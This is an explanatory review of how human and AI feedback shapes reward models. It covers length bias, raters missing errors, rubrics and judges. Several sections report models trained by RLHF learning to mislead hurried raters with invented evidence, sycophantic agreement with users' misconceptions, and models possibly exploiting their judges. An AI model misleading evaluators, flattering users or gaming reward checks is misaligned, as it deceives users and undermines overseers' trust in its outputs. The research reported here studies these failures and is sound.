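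To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to change an answer's length without changing its content, which is hard to do. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make answers longer and "change *nothing* else". Yet in their sample pair, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gained a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. The longer version had more information and more jargon, so a reward model that preferred it wasn't necessarily rewarding padding. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which rewrote pairs of answers so that the shorter one became the longer one, similarly warns that rewriting to a target length may also change quality.

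Even a clean test of padding wouldn't show how long an answer should be. *One Bias After Another* therefore allows a reward model to favor longer or shorter answers, as long as wordiness never leads it to prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. It tests this with school mathematics questions, comparing a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer to each. This works because a program can check the answers. For a similar test of long-form answers, people would first have to establish which claims were true.

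## Errors that raters miss

Raters can penalise only the errors they notice, so the penalty for an error depends on how easy it is to see, however much harm it could do. If two answers are identical except that one contains a false claim, a rater who notices the error picks the other answer, and a rater who misses it picks at random. If raters notice the error 90% of the time, the correct answer wins 95% of the votes, and a reward model that fits those votes scores the correct answer 2.9 points higher. If they notice it 20% of the time, the correct answer wins 60% of the votes and scores only 0.4 points higher.

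Raters can even reward an error they miss. An invented statistic, for example, may make an answer look better informed. If 80% of raters don't notice that the statistic is invented, and 70% of those prefer the answer that contains it, that answer wins at least 56% of the votes.

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT produced fewer hallucinations (false statements that look plausible at a glance) than GPT-3. They didn't test this directly, because raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They relied on earlier research in which retrieval reduced hallucinations, and on ratings in which WebGPT matched the demonstrators on accuracy. Those ratings are weak evidence, because the people who gave them had the same difficulty spotting hallucinations. WebGPT's remaining hallucinations were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining sources, which a rater can catch only by comparing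 the answer closely with the quotes.

The WebGPT paper warns that WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations. People tend to trust automated systems too much, so users might rely on WebGPT even for questions unlike those it was trained on, where it can make more mistakes than people do. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but readers may have been more likely to believe the ones it did make.

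### A confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. They had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, instructing them in some prompts to sound authoritative and in others to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked which kinds of error each text contained. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

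| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative texts, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. That may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

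The researchers' figures are rough. They checked at most about 60 texts of each kind, so each percentage has a margin of error of around ten points. They also knew what the study was testing. The crowdworkers' figures come from several times as many texts.

The crowdworkers also worked fast. They were instructed to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but judging by their rates of pay, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of texts. WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes and had the relevant quotes in front of them, so they would probably have caught more errors.

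First impressions, as well as tone, may affect how raters judge errors. In another part of the study, crowdworkers sometimes saw a text that answered a different request from the one on screen. They marked such texts as less factual, although they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is good and then judge its individual errors accordingly.

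Crowdworkers gave more assertive answers higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward a confident tone, though good answers may also sound more confident. The effect probably varies between groups of raters, since Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favoured definitive answers while PRISM's participants marked down definitive opinions.

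When crowdworkers had first checked a text for specific errors, their overall scores reflected those errors more closely than the scores of people who had only rated quality. This finding supports OpenAI's detailed procedure for WebGPT, since marking claims before voting may make votes more sensitive to errors. For most of the project, however, OpenAI required raters to mark claims in only a tenth of comparisons.

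### Training against hurried raters

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone on purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human feedback makes answers more misleading without any instruction to mislead. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Their main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question, a small language model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of such arguments or to general votes on Chatbot Arena.

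Thirty-five people then judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They could see the passage but had only three minutes. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they could do little more than search it for relevant parts.

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
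| Raters' error rate | From 42.9% to 58.5% | From 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | From 41.0% to 65.1% | From 46.7% to 70.2% |

Training with the task-specific reward model barely changed the share of correct answers, but afterward raters judged the answers less accurately than chance. The results were similar for computer programs. Student programmers, who had ten minutes to judge them, accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs before the model was trained and 47.9% after.

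A higher acceptance rate for wrong answers isn't always a bad sign. For example, a model might give 100 wrong answers, 50 with an obvious error that raters catch 90% of the time and 50 with a subtle error that they catch 20% of the time.

| | Wrong answers | Accepted by raters | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Training corrects 40 obvious errors | 60 | 41 | 68% |
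| Training turns 40 obvious errors into subtle ones | 100 | 73 | 73% |

The acceptance rate rises in both cases, but raters accept fewer wrong answers in total when training corrects the obvious errors. Wen and colleagues' results look more like the harmful case, because correctness hardly improved and they calculated the acceptance rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

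The raters' comments suggest that the model's arguments became more consistent after training and its invented evidence more convincing. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or offered quotations unrelated to its choice. In one case after training, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic figures, which the rater cited as a reason to agree.

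Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for choosing the right answer. The model then answered more questions correctly, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the problem came from the reward models rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about realism

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the answering model had received only about the first 500 tokens of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't check whether its answers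 were correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was again close to chance.

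Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long sources either. The second argument is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question couldn't read the passage.

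The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces effects of this size. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether raters would have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment can't show how strong that incentive is in practice.

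WebGPT falls between the two set-ups. Its answering model could read whole pages, so it could learn to answer correctly, but its reward model was given only the passages that the answering model had quoted. The reward model therefore had no evidence of an error that only the rest of the page would reveal.

### Agreeing with the questioner

People are especially likely to miss an error they already believe. An answer that repeats a user's mistake gives the user no reason to doubt it. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval this way sycophancy.

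Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected which response raters preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. But no single feature changed the chance that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

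The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong, while the other agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the language model Claude 2 had rated the misconception as more plausible.

These crowdworkers were not the users in the prompts, so they can't have voted for the false reply because they wanted their own stated views confirmed. Either they shared the misconception or the argument convinced them. The test was hard because Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to pick each false reply from 4,096 attempts.

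The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. For the most plausible misconceptions, it scored the false reply above the full correction 45% of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the false reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections without an explanation contain much less detail than the false replies, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers.

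Optimising for this reward model didn't always increase sycophancy. One measure was how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. This became less common when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but more common during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' votes can't be its only source.

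In WebGPT's 60-question test, questions that affirmed a false belief tended to get less accurate answers, which may be a sign of the same problem. But each model answered only 20 questions of each kind, so an accuracy figure could be off by about 20 points. Every model in the test also used a reward model to pick its answers, so without the imitation model for comparison, the test can't show whether the raters' votes made the problem worse.

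### Newer models

Sycophancy has persisted in later models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, seldom dropped an answer because the user objected. Every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included imitation of example answers as well as preference training, so the contrast with base models doesn't show that raters' votes caused the sycophancy.

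*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. Training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and the use of true statements to mislead.

The problem has also affected GPT-4o, which has a very large audience. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues argue that deployed systems have learned from users' feedback to mislead people. This feedback differs from paid raters' votes because a rater can follow instructions to check claims, while a user may reward an answer just for being pleasant.

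Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy doesn't measure how people perceive models' responses. Some users may see a model that changes its answer as spineless, and others as open-minded. The choices made by Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers show which replies people prefer, but not whether they recognise flattery.

### More time, more skill and better tools

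A developer could hire better raters than these experiments used and give them more time. Wen and colleagues kept 35 of the 45 raters they hired for the question-answering task after screening them, but acknowledge that they didn't test how the results vary with rater skill.

Even experienced reviewers with time to check can miss many errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than a model OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the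 bugs.

The critic model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code.

The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some of those comments. Working together, the contractors and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

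Checking facts is also difficult. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters judged 75.1% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the AI fact-checker. About five people rated each sentence, and taking their majority verdict raised accuracy to only 80.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Raters evidently tend to go wrong on the same sentences, so extra votes will leave many errors undetected.

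Jain and colleagues raised accuracy to 89.3% by accepting the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and letting people decide the rest. Showing those people search results and quotes raised it to 91.3%. Even a modest improvement in detection could matter for training. In the example of two nearly identical answers, if raters had a 50% chance of noticing the error instead of 20%, its penalty would rise from 0.4 to 1.1 points.

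*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) notes that thoroughly reviewing one conversation can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that LLM judges with checking tools reached the correct verdict on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It suggests that time limits and fatigue may have affected the annotators.

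But assistance can also introduce errors that raters miss. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, and 55% when it was off by four. They rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, which limited both the harm from its errors and the benefit when it was right. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people checking translations received a list of errors, some of them false. On average they removed most of the false ones, but a minority of raters frequently left them in.

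## Alternatives to a single overall vote

An overall vote doesn't record why an answer won. WebGPT's raters also marked individual claims, but OpenAI left those marks out of the final reward model. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on marks of this kind in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*.

### Marking each fault

Wu and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions that came with passages containing the information needed to answer them. A small language model wrote one answer to each question, and paid workers highlighted anything irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any claim that was wrong or that the passages couldn't confirm. They also marked sentences in the passages whose information was missing from the answer.

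The researchers then trained a reward model for each kind of fault. The relevance model gives every clause +1 if it finds no fault and −1 if it does. The accuracy model does the same for every sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score, which it learned from pairs in which one answer left out less than the other. Reinforcement learning combines the three:

reward = w₁ × (sum of relevance scores) + w₂ × (sum of accuracy scores) + w₃ × completeness score − penalty for drift

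During training, each clause or sentence receives its own score as soon as it ends, whereas WebGPT's model received only one score, at the end.

The same workers also voted on which of two answers was better overall. Either kind of feedback took about six minutes per question, and the workers agreed more about specific faults than about which answer was better. A reward model trained on the overall votes predicted only 57.2% of them correctly. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly, although these were different pairs.

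Workers then judged answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on separate rewards made fewer factual errors than the one trained on votes, and its answers contained less irrelevant or repetitive text. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Training on votes also reduced factual errors, but it made answers more repetitive or irrelevant than before.

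Overall preferences were closer. Workers preferred the model trained on separate rewards 30.5% of the time and the model trained on overall votes 24.5% of the time. That lead of 12 answers out of 200 could be due to chance. Still, the model trained on separate rewards did at least as well on overall preference as the model trained directly on it.

### Choosing the weights

A model can train on separate rewards only after someone has combined them into one number, and the weights can decide which answer wins. Suppose two answers to the question about onions get these invented scores:

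| | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long answer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

| Weights for relevance, accuracy and completeness | Short answer | Long answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.80 | 0.83 | Long |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | Short |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Long |

If relevance and accuracy have equal weight, the long answer wins whenever completeness has more than five-sixths of the weight of either one. Few people would have a firm view on whether completeness should have slightly more or slightly less than that.

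A weighted sum also differs from the ordered list that OpenAI gave WebGPT's raters. Under a strict reading of that list, extra information can never make up for an unsupported claim, whereas in a weighted sum enough of it can, unless support is weighted so heavily that the smallest difference in support outweighs everything else.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the weights by changing only the relevance weight, keeping accuracy at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3.

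| Weight on relevance | Clauses without a relevance fault | Sentences without a factual fault | Average length (shortest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 132 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 146 |

When the relevance reward had less weight, the model took more text from the passages, which made its answers more accurate but often off the point. When the researchers removed that reward, the answers became about three-quarters longer and consisted largely of copied text. Without the accuracy reward, the model answered directly but made little use of the passages and invented facts.

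These percentages come from the same reward models used in training, so they may exaggerate the changes. But when the researchers read the answers to 30 questions themselves, they found the same trade-off in 24 of the questions.

### Rewards for citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, applied the same idea to citations, with automatic checks in place of human marks. Their model, LLaMA-2-7B, received a question and five retrieved passages. It first learned to imitate cited answers by ChatGPT, then trained on three rewards:

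- For correctness, the answer gains 0.2 for each key fact it includes from a prepared list and loses 0.2 for each one it omits.
- Each sentence gains 0.2 if the passages it cites support it, and loses 0.2 otherwise.
- Each citation gains 0.2 if it helps to support its sentence, and loses 0.2 otherwise.

A separate language model decides whether a passage supports a sentence. A sentence with one good citation earns 0.4, and adding a useless second citation cuts that to 0.2. In Search Arena's votes, by contrast, irrelevant citations seemed to help an answer almost as much as supporting ones.

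Huang and colleagues also trained a version on the same rewards summed into one score per answer. Both versions used the same checks and weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of tying each reward to a particular sentence or citation. The version with separate rewards did better on almost every measure. Its best form combined reinforcement learning with a search that kept the most promising sentences as the model wrote. On ELI5 questions, it beat ChatGPT, which it was first trained to imitate, by an average of 10.6%.

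The same checks supplied the rewards and most of the test scores, so the model may have raised its scores by learning to exploit the checks' mistakes. Like GopherCite's raters, the checks test only whether claims are supported.

### Rubrics for long reports

Marking every fault is slow when a report runs to thousands of words. Developers increasingly use rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain and which mistakes it should avoid. A judge, usually a language model, scores the answer on each item.

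For *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for research reports, people wrote all the criteria. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, describe 101 questions with 2,593 criteria between them. One person drafted each question and its rubric, another reviewed them, and a third made the final changes. Every criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge gives a mark of 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

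score = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ (positive weights)

Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 are supposed to be mandatory, but the formula doesn't enforce this. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a report that meets only the 5-point criterion scores 0.5, and so does a report that misses it but meets the other two. By the benchmark's own scale, the second report is "fundamentally flawed or incorrect".

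LLM judges agreed fairly well with human markers when each criterion could only be marked as met or not met, with F1 scores (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) between 0.72 and 0.76. Allowing partial credit lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit mainly adds ambiguity, although some drop is natural with three possible marks instead of two.

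Agreement also depended on how the criteria were worded. Adding a short example to a criterion raised agreement by about three points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by around 15 to 20 points, probably because the new wording changed their meaning.

Longer reports still tend to score higher when they are graded with rubrics. For reports by Google's and OpenAI's systems, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28. This may reflect real content, since a longer report has room to meet more criteria, but Sharma and colleagues say that ruling out a bias in the judge would take a controlled experiment.

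The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. At that rate, rubrics for 9,000 training questions would take about 250,000 hours, so language models usually write the rubrics used for training.

### A system trained on rubrics

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a cited report. The model first learned from about 16,000 examples of research by stronger AI systems, mainly GPT-5, and then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions.

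For most of the questions, a language model starts the rubric by reading web search results and writing criteria for a good answer. These criteria apply throughout training. DR Tulu then researches and answers the question several times. GPT-4.1 reads these answers and the searches behind them, then proposes up to five new criteria that would separate the better answers from the worse ones.

Some new criteria reward a strength, such as relevant information that one of the searches found. Others penalise a fault, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look more precise. In a small demonstration, a model that was supposed to write a survey paper sometimes produced Python code instead. The original rubric didn't cover this. After new criteria penalised the code, it became less common.

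GPT-4.1-mini then marks every answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the system combines the marks with the same formula as in *ResearchRubrics*. It discards any added criterion that gives all the answers the same mark, and keeps those whose marks vary most. This saves effort because the training method rewards an answer for scoring above the others to the same question. But if every answer makes the same mistake, the system discards a new criterion that would catch it. This kind of rubric training is still a form of comparison, and it can teach the model only about differences between its own answers.

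DR Tulu also received smaller rewards for correct formatting, searching up to three times, and good citations. The citation reward depends 60% on whether the citations support the claims and 40% on whether they point to real search results. An uncited claim doesn't lower the reward if the judge decides that it doesn't need a citation.

Shao and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks of long answers about science, health and general topics.

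| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model with the same search tools | 31.9 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after training on rubrics | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 64.9 |

On one of these benchmarks, a question cost about $0.002 to answer with DR Tulu and $1.80 with OpenAI's system.

The search results improved the rubrics. In short training runs that started from an average score of 54.7, criteria based on a search raised the score to 56.7, criteria a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and one general instruction for all questions barely changed it, at 54.8. Adding new criteria during training raised the score by up to two more points. A strong judge wasn't essential. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu was built on, both wrote and applied the criteria, the gain over imitation after 1,000 steps was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the GPT models.

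All four benchmarks use rubrics too, so the gains show that DR Tulu got better at covering the points on such lists. It is less certain that readers would prefer its reports. Its biggest gain, 16 points, was on ScholarQA-CS2. That benchmark's scores matched expert readers' choices on only about half of pairs, though they did better at ranking whole systems. Shao and colleagues also found that the training runs with the highest rewards didn't always do best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the model sometimes learned to score well with the judge used in training.

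*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also use rubrics to train research agents.

### Rubrics compared with votes

*JudgmentBench* tested whether rubrics or votes better detect known differences in quality. It used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or revising a clause in a contract. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The researchers set the level by telling the model how much depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to aim for.

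Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, alternated between two methods. For one task, they scored three responses, one at each level, against a rubric written by legal experts. For the next, they compared that task's three responses in pairs and voted for the better one in each pair.

| | Rubrics | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Better response came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
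| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ much more than the percentages because they combine all the judgements on a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each judgement is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

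The rubrics did poorly partly because most criteria failed to separate the levels, and about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties. The rubrics may have asked for specific legal points that responses at every level included, while the levels differed in depth and nuance. The result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general. *JudgmentBench* didn't train any models, so it doesn't show which method would give a better reward.

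The higher-level response was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, which further complicates the result. To see how much length mattered, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker response in some pairs, making it longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then judged 300 of these reversed pairs.

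The excellent response had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the reversed ones. If length had made no difference, it would have stayed at 70.3%. If length had been all that mattered, it would have fallen to 29.7%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that doesn't:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

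This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the excellent response's advantage over chance is associated with length. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%, and the estimate assumes that being longer helps a response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

*JudgmentBench* cautions that this may not be bias. Good legal work often covers exceptions and details, which makes it longer. Claude may also have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker responses, which would have given the lawyers good reason to change their votes.

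### Judges that can search

Both votes and rubrics depend on a judge who can tell whether a claim is true. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* gave LLM judges tools for checking answers. The judge first decides whether a tool would help. For factual answers, it splits the text into individual claims, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. It then uses the search results to compare the two answers. For code and mathematics, it can run programs. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary LLM judge chooses between the answers.

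One test of fact-checking used pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. When GPT-4o was simply told to pick the better answer, it was right 63% of the time, or 81% with search. A more careful prompt, which had GPT-4o write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without search, and search added only two points. Human annotators were right 76.8% of the time when they chose a winner, but they called a tie in 18% of cases.

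Tools helped most with hard programming problems, where accuracy with the careful prompt rose from 38% to 72%. In one test on difficult mathematics, they did worse than the careful prompt alone. On tasks the tools weren't designed for, accuracy fell by less than two points.

These judges came from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and newer models may gain more or less from searching. The test was also simple for a judge that checks facts, because the planted errors determined which answer was better. A judge choosing between real answers would still have to weigh a small error in one against a missing explanation in the other. But a judge that can search could open the cited pages, which the LLM judges in the citation experiments couldn't do.

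### What developers use now

Public evidence about current training is limited, but two openly documented projects show how votes, rubrics and automatic checks can be combined. Miroyan and colleagues cite Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of a model trained on Search Arena data. *Olmo 3* (2025) confirms that its developers used the data, but they took only the users' questions.

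Olmo 3's developers kept Search Arena questions that needed a web search and called for a long answer with verifiable claims. A GPT-5 agent searched the web and answered them, and Olmo 3 was trained to imitate the agent. The resulting set, which also includes questions from other sources, has about 6,600 examples. DR Tulu's developers also used Search Arena, keeping only about 10% of its questions and replacing the users' votes with rubrics.

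Olmo 3 does train on comparisons at a later stage, but software picks the winners. In many pairs, the winner is the answer from a large model and the loser is the answer from a much smaller one. In others, GPT-4.1 judges answers from several models. At first, training on these judged pairs gave worse results than training on an older dataset, probably because nearly all the answers were good, so the winners hardly differed from the losers. The developers fixed this by including answers from weaker models and always using the worst answer as the loser.

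They also found that both kinds of pair favoured longer answers. For conversations, they kept only pairs in which the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. The final stage, reinforcement learning, combines automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and code with an LLM judge's scores for general chat.

| | DR Tulu | Olmo 3 (instruction-following version) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | Mainly GPT-5's research | Answers from several models, including GPT-5's web research |
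| Comparisons | Between its own answers, through rubric scores | Between models of different strength, or judged by GPT-4.1 |
| Main reward in reinforcement learning | Rubrics written and marked by language models | Automatic checks and an LLM judge |
| Use of Search Arena | Questions | Questions |

In both projects, language models did most of the work that human raters had done for WebGPT. People still supplied many of the questions, and they may have influenced the results indirectly through the votes used to train the GPT models that acted as teachers and judges. But the Allen Institute took part in both projects, so the projects provide little evidence about how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic train their search products.

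### Who decides what counts

One objection to all these methods is that choosing criteria and weights also involves value judgments. In *ResearchRubrics*, a good explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs even if the user didn't ask about them, but someone else might consider costs irrelevant. The people who wrote the benchmark's criteria had strong backgrounds in science and technology and worked on topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists. When a language model writes the criteria, as in DR Tulu, they reflect the model's standards for a good answer instead of those of human writers.

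Defenders of rubrics usually reply that people can at least read the criteria and dispute them. *JudgmentBench* makes this point despite its poor results for rubrics, because a rubric can show why one response scored higher, while a vote records only that it won. Someone who disagrees with the criterion about costs can delete it and rescore the same reports. To remove a preference from a set of votes, they would first have to find it through statistical analysis. People can dispute the smaller rewards in DR Tulu just as easily. For example, the search reward gives credit for three searches whether or not they find anything useful.

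This advantage shrinks as the rubrics multiply. DR Tulu trained on thousands of questions whose criteria kept changing, and nobody could review them all, although researchers can inspect samples because the developers released the data. Even a clear criterion leaves room for interpretation, as disagreements between LLM judges and people over partial credit show. The lawyers' rubrics were readable and written by experts, but they barely distinguished excellent from intermediate work.

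Using rubrics alongside votes can help explain the votes and expose rubrics that miss what matters. *JudgmentBench* suggests using rubrics to inform an overall comparison rather than to produce a score. OpenAI's full seven-step procedure for WebGPT's raters already worked much like this.
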